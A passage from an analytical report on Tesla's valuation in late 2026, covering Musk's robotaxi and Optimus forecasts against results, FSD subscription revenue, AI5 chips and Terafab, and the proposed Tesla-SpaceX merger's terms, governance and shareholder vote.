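| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service until June 2025 |
| April 2022 | Mass production of a dedicated robotaxi in 2024 | Tesla showed a prototype in October 2024 |
| October 2024 | Cybercab in production before 2027, for under $30,000 | Paid rides from September 2026; orders at $29,990 in November |
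| April 2025 | Austin launch in June, then millions of autonomous Teslas by the end of the year | The pilot opened in June; the millions did not follow |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | A handful of cities in Texas and Florida by July 2026 |

Musk's record is better than sceptics sometimes admit. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, as he said it would, and the date and price he gave for the Cybercab look accurate two years later. But his forecasts of how many cars there would be, or how many people could use them, were wrong by factors of hundreds or thousands. The current fleet of about 1,000 Cybercabs is a thousandth of what he expected for 2020.

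That difference matters because the share price depends on millions of cars. An investor could reasonably believe Tesla when it names its next city and still ignore Musk's figure of two million Cybercabs. Even two million would be only about a quarter of the number in the price-based example.

Tesla's executives became more cautious about robotaxi growth during 2026. Reuters compared the July earnings call with the one a year before, when Musk had promised growth at a "hyper-exponential rate". This time analysts asked why the rollout was slow, and the executives talked about the details of opening in each city. Lars Moravy, the vice president of engineering, said regulation differed from city to city.

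That was a significant concession, because if each city needs its own preparation, Tesla's service looks more like Waymo's, and the main reason to expect faster growth is the cheaper car. But mileage began to grow quickly only after the executives' tone had changed, so they may have become more realistic just as the service started to improve.

### October's promises by early December

Elluswamy said on 21 October that the Cybercab would reach Dallas in November, and Kothari reported on 19 November that riders there could order one in the Robotaxi app. This was the easier promise to keep because Tesla already ran a robotaxi service in Dallas with Model Ys. Tesla has since announced that Cybercabs will start in Miami on 10 December.

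Tesla also moved towards selling the car to customers by the end of the year, opening orders on 13 November at $29,990 with a required $299 monthly subscription for the driving software. Klender (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* that buyers pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and that the first deliveries are for Austin. The price includes one month's subscription, so the car costs $33,279 over the first year, before tax, insurance and electricity.

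Only customers Tesla invited could order the car, so the launch does not test public demand. The car also works only inside certain mapped zones, as Tesla's taxis do, so a buyer could not use it to visit family outside the Austin zone.

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, when the company had four weeks left to meet its target, Musk said it would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month. He said Tesla was still a week or two from finishing the software that private owners need so that the car does not get stuck with no way to rescue it. He expected wider sales sometime in 2027.

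Musk's remark also supports the sceptics on costs. A Cybercab has no controls for the passenger to use, so if it gets stuck, a person or software has to help it remotely. Tesla's staff can do this for the company's own fleet. If the new software lets an owner free the car without their help, it could also reduce the cost of running the taxis, and that saving may be worth more to Tesla than the first few sales.

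Sales to the public would bring in little by themselves. A subscription of $299 a month comes to $3,588 a year, less than a quarter of the $15,000 profit per robotaxi required in the price-based example, even if the software cost nothing to provide. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* that Musk has already called the fee too high. Selling the car saves Tesla capital, but at $299 a month the company would need more than 32 million subscribers to earn the $116 billion a year required in the example.

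## What driving software, humanoid robots and chips add to the value

Musk told Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of the company's revenue and the Cybercab about 15%, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). That leaves 5% for everything else, so if Tesla's present businesses stayed at about $112 billion a year, its total revenue would have to reach $2.2 trillion. Tesla reports no revenue from Optimus yet. Apart from the taxis, driving software is Tesla's only AI business that already has many paying customers.

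### What FSD subscriptions earn

Only about half of Tesla's 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions bring in a monthly fee. The rest belong to owners who bought the software outright, for as much as $15,000, and are counted as long as the car is in use. Free trials don't count. *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026) traces this definition to Musk's 2025 pay package, which has a milestone of 10 million active subscriptions. The growth figure is sound because the 1.04 million reported for the third quarter of 2025 in Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) also includes outright buyers.

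The number of people who pay monthly for FSD has grown faster than the total number of subscribers. About 70% of the 1.1 million subscribers at the end of 2025 had bought the software outright, according to Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time*, so about 330,000 paid monthly. Tesla stopped selling FSD outright in February 2026. On the October call, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said monthly subscriptions had reached half of the total, or about 870,000.

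At the American price of $99 a month, those subscribers would pay about $1.03 billion a year. Stumpf calculated a similar figure, $1.04 billion, in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. The table compares the $1.03 billion with Tesla's annualized third-quarter revenue. The last two rows use the pay-package milestone, and the $299 is what Tesla charges Cybercab buyers.

| Paying subscribers | Monthly price | Revenue a year | Compared with Tesla's present revenue |
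|---|---|---|---|
| 870,000 | $99 | $1.03 billion | 0.9% |
| 1.74 million (if all paid monthly) | $99 | $2.07 billion | 1.8% |
| 10 million | $99 | $11.9 billion | 11% |
| 10 million | $299 | $35.9 billion | 32% |

Even the last row is less than a third of the $116 billion that the new businesses must earn in 2036 in the price-based example, and the $116 billion is profit. Ten million subscriptions is also nearly the number of vehicles Tesla has ever delivered. Reaching ten million would take about eight years at the third quarter's pace of 260,000 new subscriptions a quarter, or about three and a half years if subscriptions grew 67% a year.

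FSD probably contributed little to the rise in Tesla's third-quarter car margin, although Tesla listed subscriptions among the reasons. Monthly fees could have risen by only about $70 million from the previous quarter, roughly a fifth of the extra gross profit from the higher margin. Taneja attributed the rise mainly to a larger share of deliveries in the Asia-Pacific region, according to 东方财富网.

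Investors also don't know how long subscribers stay, because Tesla has not published its cancellation rate, though it says it will. A customer would have to pay $99 a month for more than 12 years to match the highest one-time price. Every new Tesla comes with a free month, and Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said people were signing up anyway.

Approval in more countries could help FSD grow. By October it reportedly had more than 100,000 users in nine European Union countries. Musk hoped for approval across the whole union within months, but said he wouldn't be surprised if it took until the first quarter of 2027.

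### Unsupervised driving and the owners of older cars

Tesla could charge more for unsupervised FSD, which would let the owner work or sleep while the car drives. But Tesla would probably also have to accept more of the legal responsibility for crashes. Elluswamy said in October that the software in Tesla's robotaxis would reach customers' cars as version 15, around the second quarter of 2027. Stumpf adds that it will work only in approved areas and on the newest hardware. Tesla plans to let customers' cars join its taxi network at about the same time.

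That excludes cars with Hardware 3. On the October call, Tesla skipped a question about when owners of these cars would learn whether they would get a free upgrade. According to the question, Tesla had already acknowledged that the cars could not support unsupervised FSD. Lambert reports that holders of 652,900 shares backed the question. That is only about 0.02% of the company, so Lambert's headline overstates its importance by calling it the most important question. Tesla answered nine others, including one on Optimus training data that had not made the top ten. It may have skipped the Hardware 3 question because it had not decided what to do.

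Hundreds of thousands of the owners in the FSD count bought the software when Tesla was promising unsupervised driving. Tesla doesn't say how many of them have Hardware 3, so any estimate of the cost of upgrading or refunding them relies on assumed numbers. Replacing the computer in 500,000 cars at $2,000 each would cost $1 billion, more than Tesla's net profit for the third quarter. Refunding the same owners $8,000 each would cost $4 billion. Tesla has enough cash for either, and even the refund would come to little more than $1 a share.

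The damage to trust could cost Tesla more. Its next car computer is due in 2027, and someone buying a Tesla today has reason to ask whether its computer will also turn out to be too weak. A subscriber can cancel the software but still owns the car. Musk says that FSD is the main reason people want Teslas, so if buyers stop believing his promises about it, Tesla could lose car sales as well as subscriptions.

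### Optimus: production without a number

Tesla could sell Optimus robots to other companies or use them in its own factories in place of paid workers. It expects to start with dangerous and repetitive industrial jobs and move on to housework later. It has not announced a price or opened orders.

In October Tesla said it had started producing its Optimus robot at Fremont, California, in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It designed the line for a million robots a year, and a planned second line in Texas for ten million. Musk said the first line would need at least a year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 a week. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that Tesla gave no output, orders or revenue for Optimus and left the robot's production capacity blank in the quarterly report.

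Musk said some ten thousand things have to go right, and progress can be only as fast as the slowest of them. The robot's hands are the hardest part of the hardware, because they need custom gears and have to withstand long use. Tesla is still changing parts of the design so that a robot doesn't break after a month. The AI also needs much more work before the robot can handle open-ended tasks.

Tesla has rarely shown Optimus carrying out tasks, according to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, so there is little public evidence of what the robot can do now. Musk promised a video, within a month or two, of the robot doing things that nobody has programmed in advance. A factory would need to know how often the robot fails over thousands of repetitions, which a video can't easily show.

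The earlier targets in the table come from Fortune (2025) and Longport, a financial site.

| Date | Musk's target for Optimus | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots in 2025 | Musk reportedly gave up the 2025 target, mainly because of the hands |
| 2025 | 50,000 robots in 2026 | Tesla has published no output figure |
| October 2025 | Mass production starts by the end of 2026 | Early production has started |
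| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| 3 December 2026 | "A very useful robot" at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

The hands of Tesla's Optimus robot were holding up production in 2025 and were still a problem a year later. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) treats the October date as another delay.

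The December target has the same date as the October one but sounds more ambitious. In October Musk warned investors not to expect large sales in 2027, but in December he spoke of robots "at scale" by the end of 2027 and in homes in about a year. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, points out that he gave no number of robots. He could therefore later describe a few thousand as "scale".

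The Fremont line would not justify Tesla's share price by itself, even at full capacity. If Tesla made $5,000 on each robot, a figure invented for illustration, a million robots a year would earn $5 billion, or about 4% of the $116 billion in the example. Ten million a year from Texas would earn $50 billion. Bulls who expect Optimus to supply most of Tesla's value are therefore counting on the Texas factory, which Tesla is still preparing, or on a much higher profit per robot.

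### Chips for Tesla's own use

Tesla's next chip, AI5, should have roughly ten times the computing power of the current AI4. Musk expects AI5 to reach volume production in about the second quarter of 2027, and Tesla plans to put it in Optimus around April.

Tesla plans to start setting up machinery at Terafab, the chip factory in Austin, in the first half of 2027 and hopes for test chips in May or June. It is aiming for volume production in the third quarter of 2028, although the date given in December was "late 2028". Other manufacturers will therefore have to make the first AI5 chips. Musk argues that Tesla needs its own factory because existing suppliers can't make enough chips for the number of robots he wants.

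Musk has only described using the chips inside Tesla. On the October 2025 call, he said that any AI5 chips left over from cars and robots could go into data centres, according to VectorShift's summary. The chips would then save Tesla money or let it build more robots, but they would bring in no revenue of their own, so giving them a separate value in a sum of the parts would risk double counting.

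东方财富网 reports that the Terafab chip factory could need more than $100 billion in total, over twice Tesla's cash and short-term investments. If Optimus robots sell slowly, Tesla could have too few uses for the factory's chips unless it finds outside customers.

### Whether Tesla is an AI company

Bulls argue that Tesla is developing the same AI for several products. A car and a robot both have to interpret camera images and decide how to move, and both will use the AI5 chip. If what Tesla learns in one product improves the others, it can spread the research cost over all of them, unlike a rival that makes only taxis or only robots. Musk also says no car on sale can compete with FSD and no other general-purpose humanoid robot comes close to Optimus.

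The evidence for this is good for cars and weak for robots. Elluswamy said the Cybercab learned from data that Model 3s and Model Ys had collected and did not need huge amounts of its own. Optimus has no such fleet, and Tesla has learned very little from its millions of cars about how to grip a tool. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy, alongside training in simulation.

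Sceptics point out that cars still supply 73% of revenue. In September, *Tesla Wants to Be Seen as an AI Company* (Sirois, 2026) recommended selling the shares because investors were paying a software company's price for a manufacturer with high costs. The October results weaken part of that case, since free cash flow was positive again. But Taneja said most of the rise in the energy margin came from tariff refunds and an adjustment to warranty costs, so part of the third quarter's recovery was a one-off.

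Competition is a stronger objection than the revenue split, which describes only the present. Waymo already runs a larger driverless taxi service than Tesla's, with different sensors. Lambert says XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, and Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, face the same problems with humanoid robots as Tesla. This suggests that Tesla has no special solution yet, though it doesn't prove that the other companies' robots are as good. If several companies solve these problems at about the same time, competition could lower prices and give customers most of the benefit.

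Sirois also objects that too many things have to work at once, including chips, robots, taxis and solar factories. If four such projects each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that all four would succeed would be under 1%, but the chance that at least one would is 76%. Bulls can reply that one very large success might be enough. But they also argue that the products share the same AI, and the more the products depend on it, the more likely its weaknesses are to make them fail together.

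Some future evidence would help to settle the argument.

| Evidence | Result that would support the bulls | Result that would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| FSD cancellations and price | Most subscribers stay for years at $99 or more | Many leave, or rivals force the price down |
| Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars | Tesla releases it in many areas by mid-2027 | The date slips, or the software works in only a few zones |
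| Optimus training | The robot learns new tasks from a few examples | Each task needs a large new set of robot data |
| Optimus sales | Other companies reorder after months of use | Tesla remains the main user |

The cancellation rate for FSD could be known first, because hundreds of thousands of people already pay for it each month. If Tesla delivers the first Optimus robots to other companies at the end of 2027, repeat orders can't come before 2028.

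## What a possible SpaceX merger changed for Tesla's shareholders

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, went public in June 2026. It now earns more from AI than from launching rockets or from Starlink, its satellite internet service. On its earnings call on 20 October, Musk said that both companies had formed special committees "at the request of shareholders" to discuss a merger. He favoured one, but said the committees had not agreed on terms and might never do so, and that anyone who thought a merger was certain was "overstating it" (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*).

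Investors had been expecting a possible merger for months. On Tesla's July earnings call, an analyst asked whether combining Tesla and SpaceX would bring benefits, and Musk pointed to "more and more overlap" between them, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk hints at Tesla (TSLA)-SpaceX merger on earnings call*. Tesla's share price therefore probably reflected some hope of a merger before 20 October.

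### Why Musk can't negotiate the deal

Musk is chief executive of both companies and owns roughly 20% of Tesla and 45% of SpaceX. He has backed an all-stock merger, in which shareholders would receive shares in the combined company instead of cash. The two companies would have to agree on how much of the combined company each group of shareholders gets.

Tesla and SpaceX were together worth about $3.5 trillion on 20 October, so each percentage point of a merged company would be worth about $35 billion. If the merger terms moved one point from SpaceX's shareholders to Tesla's, Musk would gain $7 billion on his Tesla shares but lose nearly $16 billion on his SpaceX shares. On paper, he would therefore benefit from terms that gave Tesla's other shareholders a smaller part of the merged company.

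A special committee is meant to handle such a conflict. Its independent directors hire their own advisers, negotiate the terms and can turn the deal down. Musk called the arrangement an "odd kabuki dance" because he can't join a conversation about his own companies.

The arrangement still leaves him with influence. SpaceX has said any deal would need his approval, according to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). Some Tesla directors also have ties to SpaceX. Gerut notes that Ira Ehrenpreis chairs board committees at both companies, and that James Murdoch, a Tesla director, has testified that he invested in SpaceX. Tesla itself has a $2 billion investment in SpaceX, on which it recorded a $142 million loss in the third quarter.

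### What the vote requires

To merge with SpaceX, Tesla would need the support of a majority of all its shares, not just those voted, as Musk stressed in remarks reported in *马斯克称SpaceX和特斯拉已成立特别委员会，研究潜在合并* (每经网, 2026). Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against the merger. *Musk Says A Tesla-SpaceX Merger Is "A Good Idea"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) puts the threshold at 1.98 billion votes.

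Whether the deal passes depends largely on whether Musk can vote his own shares, about 0.79 billion. If he can and votes in favour, the deal needs another 1.19 billion, or 38% of everyone else's shares. If 60% of those other shares are voted, about 63% of them must be in favour. Without Musk's shares, the deal could not pass at that turnout even if every vote cast were a "yes".

There is little doubt how a SpaceX shareholder vote on a merger would go. Musk controls about 82% of the votes because one class of shares carries ten votes each and the other carries one, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*.

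Regulators would also have to approve a merger. *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) lists a possible sale of Tesla's Chinese business as another complication. In July, Musk dismissed reports of such a sale as fake news.

### How merger talk moves Tesla's price

The exchange ratio is the number of shares in the combined company that a shareholder receives for each old share. If those shares are worth more than the old one, the difference is a premium. Ignoring the wait, Tesla's price should be roughly:

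price = p × (exchange ratio × SpaceX's share price) + (1 − p) × value of Tesla alone

Here p is the probability that the merger goes through. In an invented example, a Tesla share is worth $400 if the company stays independent, and a SpaceX share costs $200. Investors expect SpaceX to offer 2.4 of its shares for each Tesla share, an offer worth $480, a 20% premium. They put p at 50%.

| Change to the invented example | Value of the offer | Tesla's share price |
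|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $440 |
| The chance of a merger rises to 60% | $480 | $448 |
| The ratio rises to 2.5 | $500 | $450 |
| The ratio falls to 2.0, so there is no premium | $400 | $400 |
| The ratio falls to 1.8 | $360 | $380 |
| SpaceX's shares fall to $180 | $432 | $416 |

If the offer carries no premium, the chance of a merger does not affect Tesla's share price. If the offer is worth less than Tesla alone, a likelier merger lowers the price. So an investor who credits merger talk for Tesla's rise is assuming that the terms will be good for Tesla's shareholders, but nobody knew the terms in October. The last row also shows one reason the two companies' shares could move together, as they did around the October results.

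Unless the merger creates new value, SpaceX's shareholders would pay for any premium to Tesla's shareholders by giving up part of their company. The share prices since October fit that pattern. Reuters reported that by 3 December Tesla had risen nearly 14% since Musk confirmed the talks, while SpaceX had fallen about 6%. *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜* (胡, 2026) put Tesla's market value at $1.68 trillion and SpaceX's at $1.88 trillion. On those figures, Tesla had gained about $200 billion and SpaceX had lost about $120 billion, so their combined value had hardly changed.

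In a merger at market prices, Tesla's shareholders would have received about 42% of the combined company on 20 October and 47% in early December. Investors may have come to expect better terms for Tesla. But Tesla's driverless mileage was also growing fast in those weeks, and November's fall in AI shares could have hurt SpaceX.

### Where the 52% came from

Phillips' late-October article on the merger cited a 52% chance that one would be announced by June 2027. The article's summary attributed the figure to "Wall Street", but it came from prediction markets, which Phillips does not name. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and costs 52 cents implies a chance of about 52%.

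On 17 October, three days before Musk spoke, traders on the Kalshi exchange put the chance of an agreement before March 2027 at 56%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Contract Puts Tesla-SpaceX Agreement Odds at 56% Before March 2027* (2026). The odds in the other market were four points lower, which is slightly odd because Musk had by then confirmed the talks and that contract allowed three more months for a deal. The contracts may define the event differently, or Musk's comments about the vote may have put traders off. But a four-point difference between two markets is too small to support much of a conclusion.

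Both figures are estimates of the chance that a merger is announced, but the p in the formula is the chance that it is completed, and an announced merger can still fail. If a merger had a 52% chance of being announced and then an 80% chance (an invented figure) of winning the shareholder vote and regulatory approval, its chance of completion would be about 42%.

Phillips also cites an estimate, based on J.P. Morgan's work, that a merger premium could put Tesla's shares near $500. Nobody has made an offer at that price. If investors had believed both the $500 and a 52% chance of completion, the close of $407.46 on 27 October would have valued Tesla without a merger at only about $307 a share, far below the $373.71 close just before Musk spoke. Investors probably expected a smaller premium, a lower chance of completion, or both.

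### The case for combining the companies

Musk argues that the companies increasingly work on the same things, including AI software, chip design, robotics, connectivity and Terafab, the chip factory they are developing together. *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) reports that he expects a merger to deepen cooperation. Dan Levy, an analyst at Barclays, linked Tesla's robotaxis and robots to SpaceX's AI projects, which include the chatbot Grok. He also saw Terafab as a possible reason to combine.

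Tesla and SpaceX can cooperate without merging, as they do on Terafab, so a merger is only worth doing if it adds something that a contract can't. Supporters reply that whenever the two companies sign a contract, someone has to check that Musk isn't favouring the one in which he owns more. A merged company would not have that problem, and it could move engineers and chips to wherever they were most useful.

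It is unclear how much a merger would be worth. CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* cites an analyst who thought the combined company could be worth nearly $5 trillion, about $1.5 trillion more than the two companies' total market value in October. Their total market value has not risen by anywhere near that much since.

### Dilution, or a rescue

One of critics' two main complaints is that a merger would dilute shareholders' holdings, leaving them with a smaller percentage of the company. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, argues that this would happen to everyone except Musk. Someone with 1% of Tesla would end up with less than 0.5% of the combined company.

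At a fair exchange ratio, the smaller percentage would be worth the same as before, because the combined company would be more than twice as large. Dow's argument about control is stronger. He thinks Musk wants more power over Tesla, where Musk still has to win over other shareholders.

Tesla's shareholders other than Musk could lose most of their voting power in a merger. SpaceX had about 13.5 billion shares and, at October's prices, would have had to issue about 10 billion more to buy Tesla at no premium. If each new share carried one vote, like every SpaceX share that Musk doesn't own, Musk would have about 70% of the votes in the combined company. Tesla's other shareholders, who have about 80% of Tesla's votes today, would have about 16%. The committees could agree on a different voting structure, and the structure they choose may matter as much to Tesla's shareholders as the exchange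 ratio.

The other complaint is that SpaceX would be rescuing Tesla. Scott Galloway, a business professor and commentator, called Tesla the "patient" and SpaceX its "organ donor". New Constructs, an investment research firm, called a deal the only way to bail out Tesla's shareholders. Third-quarter profits give this view some support. SpaceX earned $4.4 billion and Tesla $0.79 billion, so Tesla would have supplied about 15% of the combined profit, while its shareholders could expect to own nearly half of the merged company.

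Tesla has ample cash, so critics who call the merger a rescue must mean that SpaceX would be rescuing Tesla's share price. If they are right, Tesla's shareholders would gain from the merger and SpaceX's would lose, which gives SpaceX's shareholders a good reason to vote against it but not Tesla's.

Tesla shareholders have a different reason for caution, because SpaceX's price also depends on very large forecasts. Musk said SpaceX's expansion implied annual recurring revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, while its third-quarter revenue was about $58 billion at an annual rate. In a merger, a Tesla shareholder who doubts Musk's robotaxi forecasts would exchange part of that risk for another of the same kind.

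### Whether Tesla still comes first

Before the talks became official, some of Tesla's most loyal investors had begun to ask whether the company was still Musk's priority. The Washington Post reported their concerns around the start of September, according to ynet's *למה המאמינים מתחילים לאבד סבלנות בטסלה* (2026), a sponsored column on an Israeli news site. Tesla's shares had fallen more than 20% since the start of the year, and Musk was giving more of his attention to SpaceX. One investor wanted a company of Tesla's size to set measurable targets. Another, Gary Black, doubted that Tesla could expand a small driverless fleet into a worldwide network of millions of cars.

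Musk's shareholdings give the worry some basis. An extra $1 billion of value at SpaceX makes him about $450 million richer, compared with $200 million for the same increase at Tesla. He would own about a third of a combined company, so he would gain equally from success in either half. Bulls can fairly count that as an advantage of merging.

A merger would not give Musk more time, and Tesla's projects would compete with rockets, satellites and data centres for the same money. Tesla's shareholders can currently see how much their company spends on robotaxis and robots, but after a merger that would depend on how much detail the combined company chose to publish.

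### No agreement by 3 December

Several analysts now think a merger will happen, though they disagree about how much Tesla's shareholders should get. Will Rhind, who runs the fund company GraniteShares, saw how quickly both boards formed committees as a sign that the proposal was serious, but he named the exchange ratio and the vote as obstacles. According to Modern Robotics, CNBC cited unnamed sources in reporting that a deal was expected by Christmas.

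Investors hoped to hear the terms of a possible SpaceX merger at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December. A merger was not on the agenda, and Musk did not bring it up. Shareholders re-elected him and Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, although some firms that advise large investors on how to vote had opposed her.

Denholm also leads Tesla's special committee. She told the meeting that the committee's only concerns were shareholders' interests and Tesla's long-term success, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Tesla Yönetim Kurulu Başkanı, SpaceX ile birleşme konusunda henüz anlaşmaya varılmadığını söyledi*. She said the talks were making progress on "a number of complex issues", but the two sides had "not yet reached agreement and we cannot guarantee that we will".
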